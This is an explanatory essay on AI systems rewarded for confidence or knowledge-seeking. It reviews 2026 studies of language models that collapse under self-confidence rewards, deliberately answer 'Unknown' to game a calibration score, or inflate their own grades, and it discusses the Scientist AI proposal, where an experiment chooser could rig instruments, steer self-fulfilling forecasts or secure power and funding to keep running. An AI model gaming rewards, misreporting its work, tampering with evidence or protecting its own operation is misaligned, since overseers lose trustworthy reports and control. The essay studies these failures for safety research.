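We can rank the goals of certainty, prediction, accuracy and learning by how well each keeps an agent in touch with outside facts. The table compares three ways an agent might avoid that contact.

| Goal | Does overwriting its beliefs help? | Does faking its observations help? | Does making the world simpler help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Yes | Yes, if it forgets the fake | Yes |
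| Predicting its observations | Not by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy about outside facts | Only in odd cases, such as Emily's garden | No | Yes |
| Learning, scored by honest updating | No | No | No, because less is left to learn |

Certainty is the worst of these goals because an agent can achieve it by changing only its own beliefs. Prediction is slightly better, because an agent that has made itself certain of seeing zeros will still fail if it sees ones, so it has to control its observations too. Neither changing its beliefs nor controlling its observations is enough for an agent that wants accuracy, but such an agent may still prefer a world that is easy to be right about, as the forecaster that cancelled the delivery did.

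A goal of learning is the least likely to lead an agent to deceive itself, provided that the agent's score comes from honest updating. If the score comes from stored beliefs, learning becomes one of the worst goals, along with certainty. Even an honest learner may eventually stop investigating the world. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent's initial uncertainty is finite, the information it can expect to gain eventually falls towards zero, which leaves it little reason to keep looking.

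The goal of learning is also less closely tied to the truth than the goal of accuracy. It gives the agent a reason to collect evidence, but misleading evidence can satisfy it too. Suppose that B is true but the test result is "yes", as happens one time in ten. The agent becomes 90% confident in A and gains 0.531 bits, as much as if A had been true. An agent scored on accuracy would do worse after the same result, because its Brier penalty for its credence in A would rise from 0.25 to 0.81.

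An agent that seeks knowledge may also change the world to get it. For example, an agent that wanted to know how forest fires spread could learn a lot by starting one. Hibbard warns that knowledge-seeking agents could still protect themselves, acquire resources and do other things that their designers did not intend. He also expects AI agents in general to seek out information that others want to keep secret, because it helps the agents make predictions.

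## What happens when language models are rewarded for their own confidence?

Certainty came out worst in that comparison of goals, and AI developers have tried something close to it. They often improve a language model by having it attempt maths problems and rewarding it for correct answers, but this requires an answer key, which is expensive to produce for hard problems. Because a model's confident answers tend to be right more often than its hesitant ones, several groups of researchers have dropped the answer key and rewarded models for being confident. Their models are small by 2026 standards, mostly between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

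### Turning confidence into a number

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model is confident if one token gets nearly all of the probability, and uncertain if many tokens share it. We can measure this with entropy, as we did for the beliefs of knowledge-seeking agents. One common reward for a response of $T$ tokens is

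$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t),$$

where $p_t$ stands for the model's probabilities just before it wrote token $t$, and $H(p_t)$ is their entropy. The highest possible reward is zero, for a response in which the model was certain of every token.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4. The entropy is 0.97 bits. Raising either city's probability to 0.99 reduces the entropy to 0.08 bits and earns the same reward, because the formula doesn't depend on which city is the capital.

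A reward based on token-level entropy is higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible tokens at each step. Trajectory-level entropy instead averages the log-probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote, and a cruder reward multiplies their probabilities together. Self-certainty measures how far the model is from treating every token as equally likely. Majority voting also depends only on the model's own output. The model answers the same question several times, and each response that agrees with the most common answer earns a reward.

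### An early rise and a later fall

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared all five rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and testing it on problems from American mathematics competitions. Early in training, the model rewarded by majority vote did as well as a copy rewarded for correct answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers tried many settings for each reward, and nearly all eventually led to a decline. With the most stable settings they found for majority voting, the collapse came after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

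The model failed in different ways depending on the reward. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities led to very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens scores 0.35 and a response of a hundred tokens scores 0.00003, so the model scores higher by leaving out its reasoning. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, because they average over tokens and repeated text is easy to predict. If a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 1 bit, adding 900 tokens of almost perfectly predictable repetition lowers the average to about 0.1 bits without improving the answer. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting, and it didn't collapse with either during the first pass through the problems.

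### Strengthening the first guess

He and colleagues prove a theorem about why this happens with majority voting. Suppose a model answers "12" to a problem 40% of the time and gives every other answer less often. "12" wins the vote, so training rewards it, which makes it more common in the next round, and it wins again. In an idealised version of the process, every round multiplies the odds of "12" by the same factor. If the factor is 2, the probability of "12" rises from 40% to 57%, then to 73% and 84%, and it passes 99% in the eighth round.

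Real training moves only part of the way in each round. But if the most common answer never changes and every round makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time. The calculation is the same whether the right answer is 12 or 15. He et al. extend the analysis to the confidence rewards. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) likewise describes all rewards of this kind as reinforcing what the model already prefers.

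He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model just became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

However, training on one problem can change a model's answers to others. In a further test, He and colleagues picked six problems for which the highest-reward responses were mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. The model still learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on.

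*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for how majority voting can work despite wrong votes. Each training step combines the signals from a large batch of problems, and a problem's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. If the wrong votes in a batch push the model in different directions, they mostly cancel out, while the correct votes push it in a shared direction. Across five models, the paper found that majority votes and correct answers would on average change the model in the same direction. Reversing a random 30% of the correct labels didn't alter that direction.

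On problems outside the training set, the model's most common answer also changed from wrong to right about three times as often as it would by chance under repeated sampling. So the claim that training only reinforces the answers a model already gives most often is roughly right for a single problem but too strong for the model as a whole.

Wilson and colleagues found that rewards favouring one kind of response on every problem, such as confident responses, do measurably worse because their errors are in the same direction and don't cancel out. Even majority voting led to worse final results than training on correct answers.

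### Why more problems make things worse

Whether training stays stable depends heavily on the number of problems. He et al. trained the model with majority-vote rewards on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model collapsed, meaning the reward rose while accuracy fell. They repeated the smaller tests three times, and the model always collapsed with 512 problems but never with 32.

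He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority vote was nearly always wrong. Training on these problems made the model increasingly confident in its wrong answers, yet its scores on the competition tests improved. They suggest that a model trained on so few problems memorises answers to them and otherwise changes little.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect by distinguishing parameters that affect the model's answers to every problem from those specific to one problem. The shared parameters might, for example, make the model slightly prefer a particular number. They receive training signal from every problem, while each problem's own parameters get only a small share, which shrinks as the number of problems grows. A small accidental preference can therefore grow while most of the answers are still uncertain, and having more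 problems gives it longer to grow before the individual answers settle. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem, such as "7", and gets the maximum reward because its answers always agree.

Ding tested this on a small network whose task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding built one version of the network so that no parameter could push all of its answers the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding added such a parameter back, the network collapsed again.

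In another, less successful remedy, Ding gave the ordinary network a bonus for using both answers about equally often. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers came to follow a different pattern unrelated to the sums.

He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) disputes this for majority voting. It proposes updating the model only on its reasoning, not its final answer, and argues that this provably prevents the model from drifting towards the same answer to every problem. Even if that works, a majority vote can still be wrong about a particular problem.

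### When confidence stops being informative

Programming is another test, because a computer can check a program by running it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems using four confidence rewards. For comparison, they rewarded another copy when its programs passed tests. After 100 steps, that copy solved 15.4% of the problems in a separate benchmark. The best result from a confidence reward was 16.6%, at step 30, but it didn't last. The model rewarded for self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. In the first 100 steps, the confidence-rewarded models' responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer.

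Jin and colleagues also examined whether a model's confidence still helped distinguish its correct programs from its incorrect ones. Training for self-certainty had made the model more confident in both, which narrowed the gap in confidence between them. Researchers use confidence as a reward because it correlates with correctness, so in this case the training weakened the correlation it relied on. An internal score tracks the world only while that correlation holds. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly consider rewards in general more open to exploitation the less they depend on independent evidence.

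The confidence rewards sometimes did worse than random rewards. When Jin and colleagues allowed longer responses during training, a copy of the model trained on random rewards solved 15.2% of the programming problems, while the copy trained on the best of the four confidence rewards solved 14.5%.

Jin and colleagues tried penalising the model for moving too far from its original probabilities, which delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The model trained for self-certainty had an accuracy of 13.0% after 80 steps with the penalty, compared with 9.3% after 200 steps without it. This comparison overstates the penalty's benefit, because the run without it was much longer. For the other three rewards, the penalty changed final accuracy by about one percentage point or less, and for token-level entropy it lowered it. They tried only one strength of penalty. A much stronger one could presumably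 keep the model close to where it started, but the model would then also learn less.

In one case, though, self-certainty beat the test-based reward. On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, it led by 41.5% to 34.6% and was still ahead when training ended after 105 steps. Jin and colleagues suggest that models with enough capacity can benefit from confidence rewards. But a 7-billion-parameter model in the same study deteriorated much like the smallest one, so size can't be the whole explanation. How well a model's confidence matches its correctness before training may matter more. He and colleagues think this match determines when a model collapses. They also found that models which lasted longer under majority voting gained more from training on correct answers.

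### Keeping a check on the score

Confidence can still be useful when a model's answers are also checked for correctness. In *Know When to Explore*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observed that high confidence often accompanies a clear, direct solution on problems that are easy for the model, but can be misleading on hard ones. On one problem that their model got wrong in all 32 attempts, a response containing code that wouldn't run had a higher certainty score than one with a promising line of reasoning. They therefore kept the reward for correct answers, added a small bonus for certainty on problems the model solved more than 60% of the time, and penalised certainty on harder problems. This raised accuracy on two sets of competition problems by 2.9 and 1.3 percentage points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

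He and colleagues recommend rewards from outside the model, such as whether a program runs or whether a proof checker accepts a proof. Training the model can change its confidence but not which proofs the checker accepts.

He and colleagues' own experiment was less clear-cut. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. Around step 200, the checks became less accurate as the model began to exploit weaknesses in them. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising throughout. He and colleagues class this reward as external, even though the model judged its own solutions. The training probably worked because checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

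### Paying for wrong answers

Developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately instead of for being confident. The model answers a question and gives the probability that its answer is correct. Of the answers it gives a 70% probability, about 70% should be correct.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show how this can go wrong. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses $k$ times the Brier penalty (the squared error) on its stated confidence. If its best answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and it honestly states $p$, it can expect to earn

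$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

The model can also write "Unknown" and state a confidence of zero. The answer counts as wrong, but the stated confidence is correct, so the model scores 0. If $k$ is 1, an honest attempt has an expected score of $p^2$, which is always better than giving up. If $k$ is 2, the expected score of an honest attempt is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right expects to lose 0.12 points by making an honest attempt, so it does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

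Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. They observed it in a 3-billion-parameter model that they trained to answer questions using supplied sources, after removing two of the sources at random. The table shows the model's accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correct answers, minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
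| Correct answers, minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

When the penalty was doubled, the model lost more than half of its correct answers to hard questions, but only about a sixth of those to easy ones. The formula predicts this, since giving up earns more reward only when the model is likely to be wrong. On a set of difficult maths problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero, and some responses were simply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On another set of maths problems it did almost no harm, so a bad incentive doesn't always lead to the behaviour it rewards. When Tan and colleagues removed the point for correct answers and rewarded only accurate confidence, the model got almost nothing right on any dataset.

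Like the forecaster that cancelled a delivery so it could predict that none would arrive, the model altered a fact to fit a belief, although the fact here is only whether its own answer is correct. Also, the reward is for the confidence the model states, which may differ from the confidence in its next-token probabilities.

Tan and colleagues work out which scoring schemes avoid the problem. The scheme must make honest statements of confidence the best policy, and it must also give an honest model a higher average reward the more likely its answer is to be correct. The doubled penalty fails the second condition because an honest model scores higher on average with an answer that is certain to be wrong than with one that has a 30% chance of being right.

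### Models that grade themselves

A simpler arrangement is to let the model grade its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure scored the summaries by comparing them with reference summaries.

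Africa and Ting trained each model in three ways. In the first, an outside score determined the model's reward. In the second, the model also graded its own work from 0 to 1, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward, so a model could get the highest possible reward by always giving itself a 1, however bad its work was.

When Llama's own grade was its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the reward was an outside score instead, its accuracy was about 0.20. The gap between the average grade and the average accuracy reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more when it is less clear what counts as a good answer.

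The reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92. Models whose grades had no effect still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, though a summary can be good without closely matching the reference. On the other two tasks, models whose grades had no effect showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too low.

A model can inflate the grades it gives itself while still doing the task. Mistral overrated itself but got 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting also warn that keeping grades separate from rewards may not stop more capable models from inflating them, since those models might do so to influence whether people deploy them.

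Self-grading is closer to wireheading than to self-deception. A model can write a grade of 1 without having any view about its summary, just as an agent could write "0 bits of uncertainty" in its score file while still unsure. These models may have inflated their grades so easily because they had to change only one number, whereas the models rewarded for confidence had to change the probabilities behind everything they wrote.

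### Do these models want to be confident?

The experiments don't show that these models want certainty or high grades. As Turner argues, a system trained with reward doesn't necessarily want reward. A model can learn to write short or repetitive answers because they score well, without representing its own confidence.

Before training any network, Ding reproduced the collapse in a simple simulation. Each problem was represented by a number for how strongly it leaned towards one of two answers, and one shared number shifted them all. The simulated reward rose to its maximum and accuracy fell to chance, as in a language model, even though nothing in the simulation could want anything.

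Tan and colleagues suggest that their model was selectively choosing harder problems to answer incorrectly. The model may have decided to do this, if it had worked out the scoring rule. But a model that happened to write "Unknown" more often when a question looked hard would also have received more reward on those questions, and training would have strengthened the habit. We can't tell from accuracy figures which of these happened.

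A better test would offer a trained model a new way to become certain, one it had never been rewarded for using. For example, the model could be allowed to lower its own temperature setting, which would make its probabilities more extreme without giving it any new information, rather like the cook's pill. A model with certainty as a goal would have a reason to do this, while a model that had only learned a habit of writing short answers would not. None of these experiments gave a model that choice.

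## Does choosing experiments to reduce uncertainty give a predictor a goal about the world?

A system that picks scientific experiments can become certain in more than one way. Suppose fish are dying in a lake, and a predictor thinks the cause is equally likely to be low oxygen or pesticide runoff from a nearby farm. A good test would make the predictor more certain, but so would rigging the oxygen meter to always read "low", as long as the predictor still trusted the meter.

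Bengio and colleagues' February 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI includes a component that chooses experiments, but their 2026 overview describes a system that runs none.

### From theories to a proposed experiment

The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes running research as a cycle. The system starts with some data and spreads its probability over many theories that might explain them. An experiment generator then proposes experiments that should help distinguish between these theories. People carry out or simulate the experiments, add the results to the data, and start again.

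There are far too many possible experiments to list, so the generator is a neural network that samples them. Training makes it more likely to propose experiments with a high expected information gain. Calculating the gain exactly would require simulating many theories and results for every candidate, so another network learns to estimate it from synthetic examples. Each example takes three steps:

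1. The current generator proposes an experiment.
2. The system samples a relevant theory, favouring the more probable ones.
3. The system assumes that the theory is true and that somebody runs the experiment, then samples a possible result.

The estimator learns from a number that compares how probable this result is under the sampled theory with how probable it is overall:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{theory, experiment})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{experiment})}.$$

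Suppose the experiment is to move some sick fish into tanks of lake water and bubble air through it. The fish recover nine times in ten if the oxygen theory is true and one time in ten if the pesticide theory is true, so the overall chance of recovery is 0.5. When the system samples the oxygen theory and a recovery, the number is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. When it samples the oxygen theory and no recovery, the number is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits. Without running the experiment, the system can average the number over many examples to get about 0.53 bits, which is the tank test's expected information gain and matches the earlier test of theories A and B.

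Before anyone runs a proposed experiment, the Scientist AI also estimates how likely it is to cause harm, and rejects it if the risk is too high. This check is necessary because some very informative experiments are harmful. For example, pouring pesticide into a healthy lake would clearly show whether the pesticide kills fish.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a measurement can distinguish two models without changing any decision, because both models may recommend the same action. The tank test still scores 0.53 bits even if the council will aerate the lake and stop the run-off whatever the result. The paper also warns that a system can become confident in one of several theories when all of them are wrong. If a parasite is killing the fish, a series of tests might still make the predictor nearly certain that low oxygen is the cause.

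### Rigging the meter

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that an AI designing experiments to reduce uncertainty might "tamper with the sources of information gain". The paper proposes excluding such tampering from the experiments and having the AI plan in a hypothetical world that doesn't contain its own computations. In that world, no action can alter the memory that stores the predictor's probabilities, so no plan can gain by altering it.

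This remedy protects the memory better than the instruments. The oxygen meter is in the lake, so the hypothetical world has to include it, and somebody has to define hacking so that it covers rigging the meter but not recalibrating it. The hypothetical world is also inaccurate, because the real computer sits in a building. If an experiment would overload the building's power supply, a system planning in that world wouldn't count the loss of its own computer among the effects.

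How the system scores information gain matters at least as much. Suppose somebody rigs the meter to read "low", but the program that updates the predictor's stored probabilities still treats the meter as 95% reliable. The next reading raises the stored probability of the oxygen theory from 50% to 95%. A score based on the stored beliefs therefore credits the rigging with 0.71 bits, more than the tank test gets.

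If the score comes from honest updating under the predictor's present model, rigging the meter adds nothing to the score, because the rigged meter will read "low" under either theory. The estimator in the 2025 proposal works this way, so the chooser has no reason to rig an instrument if the model correctly predicts the effect.

The estimator can still make mistakes, however, so training the generator to find experiments with high estimates will also lead it to ones the estimator overrates. This is a form of model exploitation. Some of these experiments might involve a spoiled instrument, but many would just be bad experiments.

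### A predictor that can leave a question open

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, describes a more passive system that performs no experiments and has no drive to resolve uncertainty. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages their predictions. For example, if the oxygen theory gives aeration an 80% chance of saving the fish and the pesticide theory gives it 20%, the system predicts 50% and doesn't look for a test that would improve this estimate.

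This is because Bengio and colleagues want the predictor's training target to be the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and starting assumptions. If the data leave the two theories at 50% each, a predictor that reports 50% has a perfect score. Testing the water can't improve that score. It can only produce new data, which developers may use in a later training run with a new target.

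A predictor can also be uncertain because it hasn't done enough computing, much as a student can be unsure of the answer to a long multiplication. More computing can reduce this uncertainty without anyone visiting the lake. Bengio and colleagues allow the system to use tools such as databases and simulations, but say that any learned component that selects these tools should be judged only by progress towards the fixed target. The 2025 experiment chooser doesn't seem to meet this condition, because experiments are meant to change the data.

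LawZero's main rule for training is *consequence invariance*, which means that training must not give the predictor information about whether its answers led to good or bad outcomes. Developers therefore can't reward a forecast for its effects, or pick the version of the predictor whose forecasts turned out best after release. Fornasiere and colleagues also rule out training for anticipated future performance. The experiment generator's training does something like this, since it favours experiments that are expected to make the predictor more certain. But the rule applies to the part of the system that estimates probabilities, and the researchers explicitly allow a looser standard for the part that generates ideas.

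Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. Roughly, a blind predictor has to treat two futures alike if its starting assumptions don't distinguish them. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast affects the direction. If a blind predictor's forecasts pull the number towards 5 from some position, they must pull it equally strongly towards −5 from the mirror-image position. The predictor therefore can't steer the number to 5 from every position. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that blindness is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

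If nothing chooses experiments for a predictor, it may stay uncertain for a long time. Oxygen shortages and pesticide run-off might both be worst in summer, and then years of records would not separate their effects. Someone would have to run the tank test, but they could easily use the predictor to choose it. A short program could use the predictor to calculate how likely each result is under each theory, work out the information gain for each experiment on a list, and print the one with the highest gain.

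Fornasiere and colleagues write that users have no channel for giving the system a drive to resolve uncertainty. This may be true of the predictor, but the short program would give the combined system something very similar. Bengio and colleagues, who call the code around the predictor a *scaffold*, accept that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor isn't. Their safety argument doesn't cover agents that people build this way.

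### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can affect the world even if it never proposes an experiment, because people read its forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. Investors stay away if the forecast is 0.1 and invest if it is 0.9, so either forecast comes true. A forecast of 0.8 would also come true, but only precariously. As with Bob's jump across the chasm, a predictor whose only goal is accuracy has no reason to prefer success to failure.

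One solution, suggested in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely the startup would be to succeed if nobody ever saw the answer. The paper adds that a second copy of the system could check whether releasing the answer would cause harm. But it warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, the probability may be undefined, so the system could give any answer. Heitzig objects more simply that the founder will read the answer, so the counterfactual question is about a situation that won't occur.

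During training, Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask how likely the startup would be to succeed if the forecast were 0.1, and repeat the question for other possible forecasts. The predictor can then learn how forecasts affect events without being rewarded for choosing a particular one. Getting accurate answers to these questions is still an open problem. There also has to be a way to choose which forecast to release. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the one that commits least about the future, while Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold choose by explicit and audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm.

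Heitzig argues that choosing among self-fulfilling answers is an act, and that a system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to choose. He proposes reporting a range instead. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value that the system would reach by repeatedly correcting its forecast for people's reactions. If the startup has a 30% chance without a forecast, the range is 10% to 30%. This leaves out 90%, which is also self-fulfilling, so Heitzig offers another version that includes every self-fulfilling answer. Here, that version runs from 10% to 90%, which avoids favouring either outcome but gives the founder very little information.

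### Is the chooser an agent?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, *affordances* (the actions available to it) and *goal-directedness*. The Scientist AI is supposed to be intelligent but have few affordances and no goals. The predictor can only output probabilities. It starts afresh with each question, so it can't carry a plan over to the next.

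The proposal and the later overview define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities does not qualify, but it would if its developers arbitrarily gave one category twice the weight of another.

Defenders of the design can also point out that an agent's output depends on how people will respond to it, as a salesman's pitch depends on the customer. The 2025 estimator assumes that somebody runs the experiment, so the tank test scores 0.53 bits even if the laboratory is likely to refuse. The chooser therefore gains nothing by being persuasive. This would change if developers scored it on the effects of *recommending* an experiment. If the laboratory accepts a plain proposal 40% of the time and a flattering one 80%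 of the time, the plain proposal would score 0.21 bits and the flattering one 0.42.

Critics of the design reply that an output called a proposal can still be an action. A program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player if somebody always plays its highest-graded move, even though the program itself hasn't changed. The experiment chooser predicts how each experiment would change the predictor's beliefs and favours those with the best expected result. It uses the belief formula from the argument about planning to score learning. On this view, the chooser is already planning, even if it predicts only one step ahead.

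In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) also connects doing science with agency. He defines an AI Scientist as an intelligent agent that observes the world through experiments and forms models to explain what it observes. A predictive model doesn't meet this definition, however valuable its predictions are.

The definition of goal-directedness doesn't settle the question, because it is unclear whether "all else being equal" means holding the system's own beliefs fixed. If it does, the chooser has no preference about its environment. It doesn't favour either theory, and it has no reason to want a tank test that would teach it nothing. But then neither the agent that faked its diamonds nor an agent that seized a power station to keep itself certain would have such a preference. If the definition allows beliefs to change along with the world, the chooser prefers a world in which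 the tank test takes place. This broader reading is better for judging safety, because the experiment affects the people near the lake whatever the chooser's reason for favouring it.

### Looking ahead and acting alone

The critics are right that a system that chooses experiments is planning. How risky this is depends on whether it chooses one experiment at a time or plans a whole series, and on whether it advises people or controls the laboratory itself.

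All four combinations have a goal about the world in the physical sense, since their beliefs are stored in hardware. None has such a goal in the content sense, because misleading evidence can satisfy a goal of learning too. All have one in the instrumental sense, because they learn through experiments, but some have much more to gain than others from controlling events.

Planning a series of experiments makes preparatory steps worthwhile. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes methods that choose sequences of actions when the state of a specimen or an apparatus affects what the experimenter can do later. Suppose the laboratory has time for two steps. It can run the tank test twice, for a total of 0.74 bits. Or it can build a barrier across the lake, which yields no information, and then aerate only one half, which yields 0.92 bits. A chooser that plans both steps will propose the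 barrier immediately, while one that looks only one step ahead will never propose it, however many times people consult it.

Other preparations could cause harm. A chooser that plans ahead might gain from controlling the lake's sluice gates, or from persuading the council not to treat the water until the experiment is over, even though more fish would die in the meantime. It would also have a reason to keep its project funded and its computer running.

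Machines have run their own experiments for years. King describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to distinguish them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. A robot that can only handle yeast has little opportunity to steer anything else, but a more general system could have many more actions available.

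King thinks science suits AI partly because nature doesn't try to mislead the experimenter. But an experimenter that controls its own instruments may have a reason to mislead itself if its score comes from its stored beliefs. When people run the experiments, they can refuse a proposal that would rig a meter, as long as they understand that it would.

| Type of chooser | How it could gain by steering events | How it could gain by corrupting instruments, if scored on stored beliefs |
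|---|---|---|
| Advises on one experiment | By proposing a drastic experiment with a clear result | By proposing a change that spoils the meter, if people make it |
| Advises on a series | Also by proposing preparations, such as the barrier | Also by spreading the change over several harmless-looking steps |
| Runs one experiment | By running the drastic experiment itself | By spoiling the meter itself |
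| Runs a series | Also by securing equipment, power and control of the lake | Also by preventing people from repairing the meter |

Scoring the gain under a fixed and accurate model removes the incentives in the right-hand column. It leaves those in the middle column, because the barrier and the drastic experiment provide real information. Restricting the chooser to one step removes its reason to prepare, and having people do the work gives them a chance to refuse.

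### Sampling instead of maximising

The generator in the 2025 proposal doesn't always choose the most informative experiment. Suppose it can propose any of 1,000 ordinary tests that would each yield 0.1 bits of information, or poisoning a healthy lake, which would yield 0.92 bits. A system that maximises information gain will choose the poisoning every time. A generator that samples experiments in proportion to their gain will choose it about 0.9% of the time. This is much safer for a single proposal, but over 100 proposals the generator has about a 60% chance of choosing the poisoning at least once.

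Sampling also makes the system less useful, since the proposals in this example have an average gain of only about 0.11 bits. Developers might therefore be tempted to make the generator favour the best experiments more strongly. If it sampled in proportion to the fourth power of the gain, it would propose the poison 88% of the time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that adjusting a setting called temperature can turn samplers of this kind into approximate optimisers. It also warns that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation and create similar vulnerabilities.

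The harm check therefore still has to stop the poison. It may be less effective against a series of steps that each look acceptable. If 50 experiments each carry an independent 1% risk of serious harm, the chance that at least one causes it is about 40%. Bengio and colleagues recognise the same problem with the predictor's answers, which could each be acceptable to release but add up to a larger effect. Their safety argument assumes that the total risk stays within a limit, and anyone building a real system would have to show that it does.
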